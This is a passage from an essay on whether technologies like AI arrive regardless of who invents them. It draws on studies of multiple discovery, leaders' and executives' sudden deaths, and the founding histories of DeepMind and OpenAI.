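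Dafoe later widened the idea to what he calls value erosion. If companies or countries in close competition can gain an advantage by sacrificing safety, they can also gain one by sacrificing privacy or equality, and over time they may give up anything that does not help them win. One reply is that competition often gives people more of what they value. Car makers and manufacturers of baby products advertise safety because customers will pay for it. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 extra, only 2% of buyers took them, so going without was the customers' choice. On this view, competition is dangerous mainly when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer and the seller.

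Dafoe answered that competitors may take on too much risk even when only they would suffer, because each one's effort to win lowers the others' chances and pushes them to try harder. But he agreed that the race can become much worse when the danger falls on outsiders. A driver who turned down Ford's seat belt mostly risked his own life, whereas a dangerous AI system could kill people who had never bought anything from its maker.

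## Does independent invention show that technologies arrive whoever is there?

Competition can spread a technology only after somebody has invented it. If an invention needed one particular person, then without that person there would have been nothing to compete over. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of the company Mechanize, deny that inventions depend on particular people. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but it still reaches the valley floor. Mechanize aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to join. The founders have a commercial interest in the conclusion, which is a reason to check their premises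 one at a time.

Barnett and colleagues begin by pointing out that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before people could generate it. They call this web of dependencies the "tech tree" and argue that people discover it rather than design it. As with Heilbroner's steam engine, this explains why an invention cannot come before the ones it depends on, but it doesn't show that the invention will come at all.

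Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, and that several people often make them independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the process that manufacturers still use to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues also estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022, had existed only since about 2020.

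Barnett and colleagues also argue from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, street grids around public squares, money, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer from such similarities that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

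Their last premise is that, in virtually every job, AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They expect attempts to ban AI that replaces workers to fail, as several past bans did.

Simultaneous inventors and isolated societies provide evidence on different questions. Bell and Gray lived in the same country and could read the same journals. That they developed a telephone at about the same time suggests that it did not depend on either man, but both may have depended on what they had read. To find out whether they did, we would need evidence from inventors who had read different things, such as those in societies with no contact with each other.

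### Inventions with more than one inventor

Much of the debate goes back to the American social scientists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), who listed 148 inventions and discoveries in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Four men in four countries discovered sunspots in 1611, and at least nine people claimed to have invented the telescope, according to the extracts in *Simultaneous Invention*. In a book chapter on convergence, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes a question from Ogburn and Thomas: given railways and electric motors, was the electric railway not inevitable? At least six men claimed to have thought of it.

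According to the biographical sketch *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn supposed that mental ability stays nearly constant over time. He therefore explained the timing of the inventions on his list by the growing stock of earlier inventions rather than by ability, because most new inventions recombine or modify existing ones.

The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 examples of multiple discovery in 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), and observed that people had been independently noticing the pattern since at least the early nineteenth century. He argued that all discoveries are multiples in principle, and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one of his cases, the English scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were unknown after his death, and later scientists made them again.

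In a 1963 article, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" under two conditions. The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and a good number of investigators must be paying attention to the problem. The second condition leaves considerable room for human choice, since universities, governments and investors decide much of what researchers pay attention to.

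Critics have mostly attacked the word "same". In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley relied on such lists to argue that independent teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time, and concluded that invention is largely a social phenomenon. Opponents writing in IPWatchdog (2011) complained that his evidence included oxygen and the theory of evolution, which nobody could patent because nobody invented them.

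The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton raised more general doubts in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* (2018), where he pointed out that some famous multiples were not independent. Chester Moore Hall made a lens that corrected for colour distortion and kept it secret, but John Dollond heard about it indirectly and patented such a lens in 1758. Other multiples were not alike. Newton's version of calculus was so cumbersome that it held back abstract mathematics in England for more than a century, and students everywhere now learn Leibniz's. Many were not simultaneous. In one count, only a fifth occurred within a single year, and more than a third were spread over a decade or longer.

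Leibniz's work is excellent evidence that Europe would have had calculus without Newton, but it doesn't show that Newton made no difference. English mathematicians used Newton's worse notation for a century out of loyalty to him. As with Plekhanov's trends, an invention looks more inevitable the more broadly the lists of independent inventions describe it.

### A thousand apples

Simonton also objected that if the times made a discovery certain, many people should make it at once, and groups of three, four or five independent discoverers should outnumber pairs. In fact, pairs are far more common than all the larger groups together, and single discoverers are more common still. These frequencies fit the Poisson distribution, which describes events that are individually very unlikely but have many opportunities to happen, such as deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian cavalry.

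The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already used the example of an orchard to explain such a pattern, in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Suppose 1,000 people each reach at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples, without seeing where the others reach. The chance that any one person misses a particular apple is 999/1,000, so the chance that all of them miss it is (999/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 36.8%. The chance that exactly one person reaches for it is almost the same.

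| People reaching for the apple | Apples, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four or more | 19 |

Two or more people reach for 264 of the apples, over 40% of those that anyone reaches for. Yet each apple had a better than one in three chance that nobody would reach for it that season. So multiple discovery can be common even if no particular discovery is certain in a given period. A historian who collected the cases of multiple discovery would have an impressive list, but no record of the 368 apples that everybody missed.

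But the model covers only one season, and people can pick a missed apple later. If the same 1,000 people returned and reached at random for the remaining 368, they would miss only about 24, and a third visit would almost certainly clear the tree. Simonton therefore goes too far when he says that the Poisson pattern puts deterministic explanations in the trashcan. Chance can settle who picks which apple, and when, even if somebody eventually picks them all. A missed apple hardly matters if a season lasts a year, but if it lasts thirty years, a generation lives without the invention.

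Price's orchard model also leaves out how discoveries depend on one another. In real research, one discovery can make others possible, so missing it may delay everything that depends on it. Researchers also don't choose what to work on at random. They crowd around the biggest discoveries they can see, and they stop pursuing one when they hear that somebody else has made it. Above all, there is no reason to expect the number of researchers to match the number of discoveries available.

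### How often would somebody else have done it?

In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, looks for ways to estimate how likely it is that someone else would make a discovery if the original discoverer did not. A list of famous multiples can't provide this estimate because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made, so Clancy uses studies that began with a whole population of papers or patents.

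In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. The figure is similar in structural biology, where researchers who work out a protein's shape deposit it in a shared database, usually in confidence until they publish. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these deposits to see when two teams had been working on the same protein. They found that this happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

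Patents give lower figures. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if a rival applied first, so the patent office had to rule on competing claims. It issued 1,329 such rulings between 1998 and 2014, about one for every 5,000 successful patent applications filed in that period. Clancy also looked at later applications that failed because an earlier patent covered the same idea, and estimated that inventors reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions over the following decade. He put little weight on this estimate because some of those applicants may have been copying.

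These rates imply far fewer pickers than in Price's orchard. For only 2.9% of the picked apples to have more than one picker, about 58 people would have to be picking from the 1,000 apples, and they would miss about 94% of the apples each season. Clancy similarly calculated that if the yearly chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2% to 3%, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is between 54% and 67%.

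That applies to an idea chosen at random, and most ideas are minor. Important ones attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins in Hill and Stein's data drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If an important idea had a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance of nobody finding it in twenty years would fall to 12%. The 10% is Clancy's illustration, not a measurement, but the direction of the effect is well supported.

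Counting duplicates also misses some of the people who would have made the same discovery. A scientist who reads that a rival has solved her problem usually moves on, and no record shows that she would have solved it a year later. This is the best argument for Merton's view that apparently single discoveries are really multiples. Patents provide a little evidence for it. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, rather than when it granted them, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5% to 15%. Some inventors had evidently been repeating work because they did not know about it.

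Clancy concluded that the central ideas in human knowledge would be discovered whoever was there, but that more peripheral ones might not be. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance nobody can see beforehand, because few people are working on them. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, may be an example. The writer Brian Potter, whom (Roughly) Daily quotes, noted that its scientific and technical ingredients had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Cases like this count against the essay's claim that invention follows quickly once the conditions are in place.

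### Inventors who could not read each other's work

Wars have occasionally separated scientists who used to read the same journals. After the First World War began, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's work fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to its closest German counterparts as to its closest American ones. During the war, the two sides' topics became less similar every year. Afterwards they stopped diverging but did not fully converge again.

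The Cold War lasted longer. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed areas of mathematics that Americans worked on much less. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet the arrival of Soviet mathematics after 1990 did not clearly transform the field in the United States. Perhaps the most important results had already reached Americans, or perhaps both sides had found them independently.

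These episodes are a better test of whether inventions depend on a shared starting point than the case of Bell and Gray is. A few years of separation were enough to change what scientists worked on, which is evidence of path dependence. It is much harder to tell whether separation also changes the major results.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy addressed that larger question with a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould thought evolution would take a radically different course. Kelly had suggested that rerunning the history of technology would produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

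Clancy found good reasons to expect large differences. Inventions combine existing things, and just 100 components can form 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million sets of five. People explore these combinations haphazardly, and a design that gets ahead by accident may stay ahead because it attracts more customers and more improvement. But perhaps only a small share of them are useful. Researchers can also reach the same law of nature by different routes, and unlike evolution, they can look ahead. He concluded that people can probably greatly influence the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms will tend to appear eventually.

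### The wheel that nobody used for transport

The Aztecs and the Spanish were far more isolated from each other than mathematicians in Moscow and at Harvard, so comparing the two societies should be especially revealing. Luke Drago thinks the comparison proves the opposite of what Barnett and colleagues wanted it to. In *Technocalvinism*, he named their view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago co-founded a company that builds AI to serve individual people, so he, like his opponents, has a business that depends on the answer.

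Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed. Drago replied that Mesoamericans knew about wheels and put them on children's toys, but never used them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but carried loads along them on foot. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answered that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

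The toys support part of the essay's case, because they show that people in the Americas came up with the same idea. But they count against the claim that people with the same idea will put it to the same use. If the historians are right about draught animals, the explanation is still structural, but local conditions led to a different result.

Drago objected that a determinist claim with no deadline, such as that the Aztecs would eventually have built carts, is unfalsifiable. The Spanish brought wheeled transport to Mexico, so nobody can now observe whether the Aztecs would have built carts by 1800. He also accused Barnett and colleagues of retreating from the claim that technologies appear almost as soon as they can to the narrower claim that nobody can prevent technologies that offer an overwhelming advantage. This narrower claim and Dafoe's theory both risk circularity, which their proponents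 could avoid by naming a technology, an advantage and a date in advance.

Another way to defend determinism is to exclude premodern societies. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, calls this the "no true Scotland" argument. *No True Scotland* (Maas 2026) tries several criteria for a technological society and finds none that justifies ignoring the societies that don't fit determinism. If we define a civilisation as a society with monuments, roads and an army, it is circular to argue that all civilisations developed them. Enduring art is no better as a test, because impressive works don't always survive. The Kushans built wooden towers in what is now Peshawar that dwarfed almost everything in Rome, but lightning burned them down.

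Maas took more seriously the idea that only technologies leading towards the industrial revolution matter. But scholars disagree about what caused it. Mining matters most if the decisive factor was cheap coal, and the printing press if it was the free exchange of ideas. Until scholars agree, nobody can say which other technologies didn't lead towards the industrial revolution. Maas therefore recommends considering cases of both convergence and divergence and weighing each on its merits, though he accepts that we can learn more about the present from recent societies.

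In a later essay, which Maas quotes, Heilbroner gave a reason to put less weight on the older cases. He thought that under capitalism an "economic force field" guides technical change, so its path in nineteenth-century America is easier to explain than its path in ancient China or Rome. That is plausible, and it would make the unused wheel weak evidence about companies competing to sell AI. But Aztec street grids would then be equally weak evidence, so Barnett and colleagues cannot count the similarities between ancient societies and dismiss the differences.

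### Replacing workers or assisting them

If market forces make the difference, the essay's case depends heavily on its last premise, that AI that replaces people will outcompete AI that assists them. Suppose a cleaner costs $20 an hour and cleans two rooms in that time, or $10 a room. A robot that does the job for $6 a room would replace her. But if equipment costing $4 an hour let her clean six rooms in that time, her price would fall to $4 a room, less than the robot's. Better assistance therefore makes full automation harder to sell, at least for a while.

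Barnett and colleagues can reply that the robot's price may keep falling, while the cleaner can clean only so many rooms and has to earn enough to live on. In an article that Drago quotes, Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years at roughly one in three. The reply is convincing for tasks where a person adds nothing that buyers want, but less so where customers prefer a person or the law requires one to take responsibility.

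Drago placed his hopes in "countermarkets", which form when a technology harms people and so creates demand for something to counter the harm. Workers threatened with replacement will pay for tools that keep them competitive. He proposed AI systems that learn one person's knowledge and values and work only for that person, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and powerful systems limited to narrow fields. He argued that makers of assistive AI could improve their products faster because there are more individual customers than companies. Solar power became much cheaper in this way as producers gained experience, after governments had subsidised it while it could not compete.

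The comparison with solar power shows that public money can change which technology succeeds. It is less clear that the market would do so unaided. A worker who buys an excellent assistant may show her employer how to replace her, and people who have lost their wages cannot buy one. Drago wants investment in assistive AI before mass automation because he saw this second problem. He also relied on assistance being more useful than autonomous agents, which was true when he wrote, but that advantage has shrunk quickly. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

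### Existence, order, timing and form

The essay's argument is strongest on whether a technology will be invented at all. AI that can do most jobs would be enormously valuable, everyone can see this, and many well-funded groups are trying to build it, so Clancy would expect plenty of substitutes if any one inventor dropped out. This conclusion assumes that people keep trying. The economic models in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* depend on a similar assumption. In them, random tinkering makes an industrial revolution inevitable somewhere at some time, but not specifically in eighteenth-century Britain, and not if people stop tinkering.

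The claim about order holds only where one technology depends on another. Computers had to come before language models, but as Drago noted, nobody has to build bigger arrows to build bigger shields. When two technologies are both feasible, such as tools for attacking computer networks and tools for defending them, funders can decide which to develop first.

Barnett and colleagues concede that people can change when a technology arrives, but treat this as a minor point. Yet they want to speed up automation because it could bring cures that dramatically extend the lives of billions of people now living. If automation arriving ten years sooner would save those people, the choices that determine its timing matter a great deal. They would also matter a great deal if a ten-year delay gave people time to prevent a disaster.

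Independent invention gives the weakest support to the claim that a technology will take the same form whoever develops it. With calculus, steam turbines and the Mesoamerican wheel, people reached the same broad idea and then built or used different things. Whether AI mostly replaces or assists workers depends on its form and use, so the history of invention can do little to settle that question. Hall and Héroult's coincidence is a reason to expect that someone will build very capable AI, but it gives almost no indication of how many people will still have jobs afterwards, which will depend on costs, laws and what customers want.

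## How much do individuals matter when chance removes them?

Lists of simultaneous inventors suggest that substitutes were available, but we can't observe whether Gray would have replaced Bell if Bell had died early. Plekhanov likewise had to imagine a brick killing Robespierre and a bullet killing Napoleon. But presidents, scientists and chief executives sometimes die unexpectedly, and economists have collected enough of these cases to study what happened afterward.

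Researchers use leaders' deaths to study how much individuals matter because ordinary changes of leader are misleading. American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession, and coups are rarer when the economy is doing well. So growth may pick up under a new president simply because voters removed the old one at the bottom of a slump. A fatal heart attack or plane crash changes who is in charge for reasons unrelated to the state of the country. This makes it a natural experiment, an accidental event that does roughly what a researcher would do by drawing lots.

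### Leaders who died in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken studied 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, and 57 of those deaths had usable growth figures before and after. Jones and Olken left out assassinations, since assassins may strike because a country is in trouble. For each death, they compared average growth in income per person over the five years before with the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

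It would not have helped to ask whether growth rose or fell on average, because the death of a good leader should lower it and the death of a bad one should raise it. In fact the average change was almost exactly zero. Jones and Olken asked instead whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction. If yearly growth has a variance of σ², the difference between two averages of *T* years has a variance of 2σ²/*T* even if leaders are irrelevant. Now let θ be the extra yearly growth under a leader one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five leaders in six. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, they add 2θ² to the variance. The ratio of the total to what chance alone would produce is

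*J* = 1 + *T*θ²/σ²

*J* would be 1 if leaders made no difference, but the estimate was 1.312. With five-year averages and a σ of 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. After ten years under a leader who added that much growth, a country would be about 16% richer than under an average leader.

The evidence is good but not overwhelming. If leaders had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 6% of the time on this test and 2% of the time on another, which ranks each change against changes in other years in the same country. Jones and Olken repeated the analysis with false dates, five or six years before each death, and found nothing unusual.

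The effect came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats in the sample, θ was 2.1 points, while for the 22 democratic leaders, *J* was exactly 1. Among the autocrats, the effect was strong for nine who ruled without political parties and undetectable for fifteen who ruled with them. This partly fits Hook's view that individuals matter at a crossroads, although the condition here is weak institutions.

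Groups of nine and fifteen are small, and the result for democracies is easy to overinterpret. The method compares a dead leader with the next one, so it cannot detect the influence of leaders who resemble their successors. When Japanese prime minister Masayoshi Ohira died in 1980, his own party chose his replacement. Both men might have mattered a great deal compared with a prime minister from the opposition.

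Growth has sometimes changed sharply after a leader's death. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and has grown since. But *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found few that were statistically distinguishable from zero. Luck is a large part of the reason. With Jones and Olken's σ of 6 points for annual growth, the gap between two five-year averages has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points from luck alone, more than twice the 1.5 points that a clearly better leader adds. The 57 deaths together can therefore show that leaders matter, though hardly any single death can show that a particular leader did.

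### Assassins who missed

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) compares countries where an assassin killed the leader with countries where the leader narrowly survived. The comparison is fair because, although assassins tend to strike in troubled times, whether they succeed is largely luck. In 1939, for example, bad weather kept Hitler from flying, so he had to catch a train and left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb would probably have killed him. In 1976 a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed several bystanders.

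Jones and Olken used newspaper archives to compile 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the attacker actually used the weapon, and 59 leaders died. Guns killed their target about 30% of the time and bombs only 7%, so they controlled for the type of weapon. They also compared eight characteristics of the countries and leaders before the attacks. Only population differed clearly between the successes and the failures, and one difference in eight would not be surprising by chance.

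A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move from autocracy to democracy if an assassin killed the autocrat than if the attempt failed. Ten years later the gap was 19 points, though after twenty years it had largely faded. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the country's own rules. Killing a democratic leader had no such effects. The results for war are less clear. Successful assassinations seem to have intensified small conflicts already under way, and weak evidence suggests they shortened large ones. They had no detectable effect on whether new wars began.

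A difference in outcomes between successful and failed assassination attempts could come from the effects of either, since an autocrat who survives may crack down on his opponents. Jones and Olken tried to separate the two effects and attributed most of the difference to the killings, but they warned that this step was more speculative because attempts do not happen at random.

They also found that when autocrats died naturally or by accident, institutions changed much less, and only in extreme autocracies. A violent death may disrupt a regime in ways that other deaths do not, or an ailing ruler may have time to arrange his succession. In either case, the 13 points reflect more than the difference between one ruler and the next.

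### Scientists and the fields they leave

A scientist's ideas and reputation do not pass to a successor as neatly as a ruler's powers, most of which go to whoever holds the office next. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research with similar scientists whose star collaborators were still alive. After a star's death, co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. This measure gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

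The loss was larger, about 12%, for co-authors who worked on the topics most similar to the star's, but not for those at the same institution or those whose star had connections to federal grant panels. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they could not rule out that some stars had also spoken to journal editors on their behalf.

This makes the stars look irreplaceable, but a star's co-authors are only part of a field. The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested his idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, which studied 452 stars who died while still active. They used software that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 narrow subfields where these stars had worked, and compared them with about 31,000 subfields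 of stars who were still alive.

After a star scientist died, their collaborators published about 21% less in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the subfield's papers, so publishing less reduced its output by roughly 2%, while the others added nearly 8%. The estimate of the net gain is too imprecise to rely on, but within five years the other scientists had at least made up the loss.

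Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not build on the star's work. Their papers were also unusually influential, and the number that ranked among the most-cited 1% for their year rose by about 38%.

Few of the stars were in a position to shut these outsiders out directly. Only three of the 452 had served on a federal grant panel in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. The growth was larger after the deaths of more eminent stars, and Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. Newcomers also seem to have entered less where the star's collaborators had influence over grants and journals, but the evidence is only suggestive.

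The newcomers moved their effort from other subfields rather than publishing more in total, so the deaths changed the direction of research more than the amount. As with calculus and the wheel, other people were available, but they did something different. The study cannot show whether anyone else made the particular discoveries that a star would have made.

### Chief executives

Research on companies comes closer to the position of an AI founder. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) identified 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. For the sudden deaths, they measured how far each company's share price moved around the announcement, beyond the movement they would otherwise have expected. This difference roughly reflects how investors valued the dead executive compared with the likely successor.

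| Chief executives who died suddenly | Average share-price change over four days |
|---|---|
| All | −1.0% |
| Under 59 | −3.4% |
| Over 65 | +4.4% |
| Young founders | −5.9% |
| Old founders | +7.0% |

The overall average is small, but there were large movements in both directions. In a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. Founders may have more control over their companies or be harder to remove, which would make a good founder more valuable and a bad one more damaging. But age, founder status and the other characteristics that Jenter and colleagues examined explain only a small part of the variation.

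These results help settle an earlier disagreement. In 2013 Fee, Hadlock and Pierce studied 109 deaths of chief executives and found no unusual changes in how their companies performed. Jenter and colleagues also found no significant change in average performance after sudden deaths, but they showed that gains at some companies offset losses at others. Investors could often tell which companies would do better and which would do worse. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst share-price reactions to the death failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable companies, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

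Fee and his co-authors had also tried, in a larger sample, to reproduce a well-known 2003 study by Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar, which followed executives from one company to another and found that they had large effects on both. They could not reproduce the result. Executives do not change jobs at random, which is a good reason to put more weight on evidence from sudden deaths. But share prices measure an executive's value to shareholders, which may be very different from their value to everybody else.

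### Compared with whom?

All these studies compare a person with whoever came next, in an institution or field that already existed. Mao's death offers some evidence about how Mao compared with the leaders who followed him, but not about whether China would have had a Communist government if he had died in 1920.

By the time a company's founder dies, he has hired the staff, raised the money and perhaps trained his successor. If the company carries on smoothly, that may be because he never mattered much or because he built it well. A collapse could mean that he was exceptional, or just that he neglected to prepare anyone to take over. To find out whether the company was replaceable, we would have to remove him before he founded it and see whether somebody else started a similar one.

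Deaths in very young companies come a little closer to this. Jenter and colleagues cite research on start-ups in Norway and the United States, where an entrepreneur's death seriously harmed the company's growth and chances of survival. But a founder who is essential to his company can still matter little to its industry, because if the start-up fails, its customers may simply go to a competitor that sells much the same thing.

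### Founders of AI companies

A founder who controls most of the votes in an AI company resembles an autocrat without political parties, since nobody inside the company can easily overrule him. Other findings suggest that he would matter. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) studied what happened when chief executives went to hospital, which takes them away from work without replacing them. The effects on the company were larger when the executive was young, when the company was growing or under family control, and in industries that depend heavily on skilled people. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effects.

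The evidence on company size points the other way. In Jenter and colleagues' data, share prices fell by an average of 6.7% after sudden deaths in the smallest third of companies but rose by 1.6% in the largest third, which is a reason for caution about giants such as Google. Evidence from the AI industry is thin. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 because it thought he had not been candid with it, and NPR reported that Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct. Neither departure happened by chance, and both men were back within two weeks.

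The comparison with autocrats is weakest for effects outside the company. People under a dictator can't easily switch to a rival government, while an AI company's customers and engineers can move to a competitor with similar aims. Suppose a company does a quarter of the research on the most capable AI models, and its research slows by 20% when it loses its founder. The whole field would then lose 5% of its research, or 2.5% if rivals made up half the loss.

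Rivals might make up for more than half of the loss, or less than half. In the life sciences, other researchers made up for all of it, but they could often start with an ordinary laboratory. Azoulay and colleagues warned that their findings may not apply to fields that need expensive, specialised equipment. Training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power, so the replacements would probably come from a few existing competitors, leaving less room for outsiders with different ideas.

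This arithmetic treats a founder's contribution as an amount of research, but a founder also decides what to do with the results. He may let anyone download the company's models, refuse to sell them to armies, or hold one back for six months of testing. If his successor reverses such a decision, rivals won't necessarily make up for the loss by working harder, because they may never have wanted to make the same choice.

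As in the game between two companies, the effect of his caution on the rest of the industry depends on whether rivals would still race if he held back. His death could set off a race if his caution had been restraining them, but it would make much less difference to how carefully the industry as a whole proceeds if they would have raced anyway.

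## Which people's decisions shaped AI, and would others have made them?

Economists can study dozens of autocrats and chief executives who have died, but the leading AI companies are few and young, and most of their founders are still working. Those founders have left an unusually good written record, largely because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which he had helped start as a non-profit. The lawsuit made years of private email public, and several of the founders testified in the spring of 2026.

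The witnesses had a lot of money at stake, so the emails they wrote at the time are usually better evidence of their motives than what they told the court. The verdict is also little help, because the jury found in May that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Seven decisions come up in most accounts of how AI reached its present state. The record usually shows who made each one and what else they could have done. We can only guess how long it would have taken someone else to do the same, though some guesses have much better support than others.

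### DeepMind and its buyers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in September 2010 to build a general artificial intelligence. The idea was unfashionable, which was part of its appeal to the investor Peter Thiel. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Thiel stopped investing in late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. If DeepMind was mainstream by then, other founders could soon have raised money for a similar company.

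Hassabis needed enormous computing power and disliked raising the money for it. Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk, an early investor, tried to organise another bid. According to R&D World's timeline *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*, he and a partner spent an hour at a Los Angeles party talking to Hassabis on Skype from an upstairs closet. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $500 million.

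Large companies would have built neural network laboratories without DeepMind. Google already had one, Google Brain, and had bought the AlexNet team's company the year before it bought DeepMind. DeepMind's speciality, programs that learn games by trial and error, might have taken a year or two longer to develop. DeepMind's choice of Google as its buyer probably mattered more, because OpenAI's founders said they started a rival partly because they feared Google. Musk tried to stop the sale, but he may have helped cause it by bragging about his investment in DeepMind to Google's co-founder Larry Page.

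### A quarrel and a new laboratory

Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had insulted him. He testified that he had raised the dangers of AI with Page in 2015, and that Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

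Musk's quarrel with Page does not fully explain why OpenAI was founded. Musk had already told Hassabis in late 2013 that Page should not control the future of AI, which was before the quarrel by Musk's own dating. The proposal for a laboratory came from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In the earliest message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, sent on 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he thought that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a kind of Manhattan Project whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation".

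The quarrel therefore explains Musk's enthusiasm better than OpenAI itself, but his enthusiasm was valuable. He insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others didn't provide, and in the end he gave about $38 million. He also recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google while DeepMind was preparing huge counter-offers to the new staff.

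Altman had a spare building and had proposed other rich people for the governing board, including Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Without Musk, he would probably have started something smaller, perhaps without Sutskever. If neither man had acted, another rival to Google would probably have appeared within one to three years, since companies were already competing fiercely for researchers. Greg Brockman, another founder, noted in early 2016 that Facebook had offered one of OpenAI's recruits about $1.25 million a year.

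That other rival might have been an ordinary company with no promise to benefit humanity, but its arrival would still have spoiled Hassabis's plan to gather the best researchers into a single careful project. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. *Book review: The Infinity Machine* disputes this, arguing that Mallaby's own evidence shows Altman and Musk setting off a race for reasons unrelated to China, the usual excuse for racing. Both could be partly right. It seems impossible that a single project could have kept every wealthy competitor from hiring its staff for long, but a race that began five years later could have gone differently.

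### Google publishes, OpenAI scales up

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Earlier networks worked through a sentence one word at a time. A transformer can compare all the words in a sentence at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

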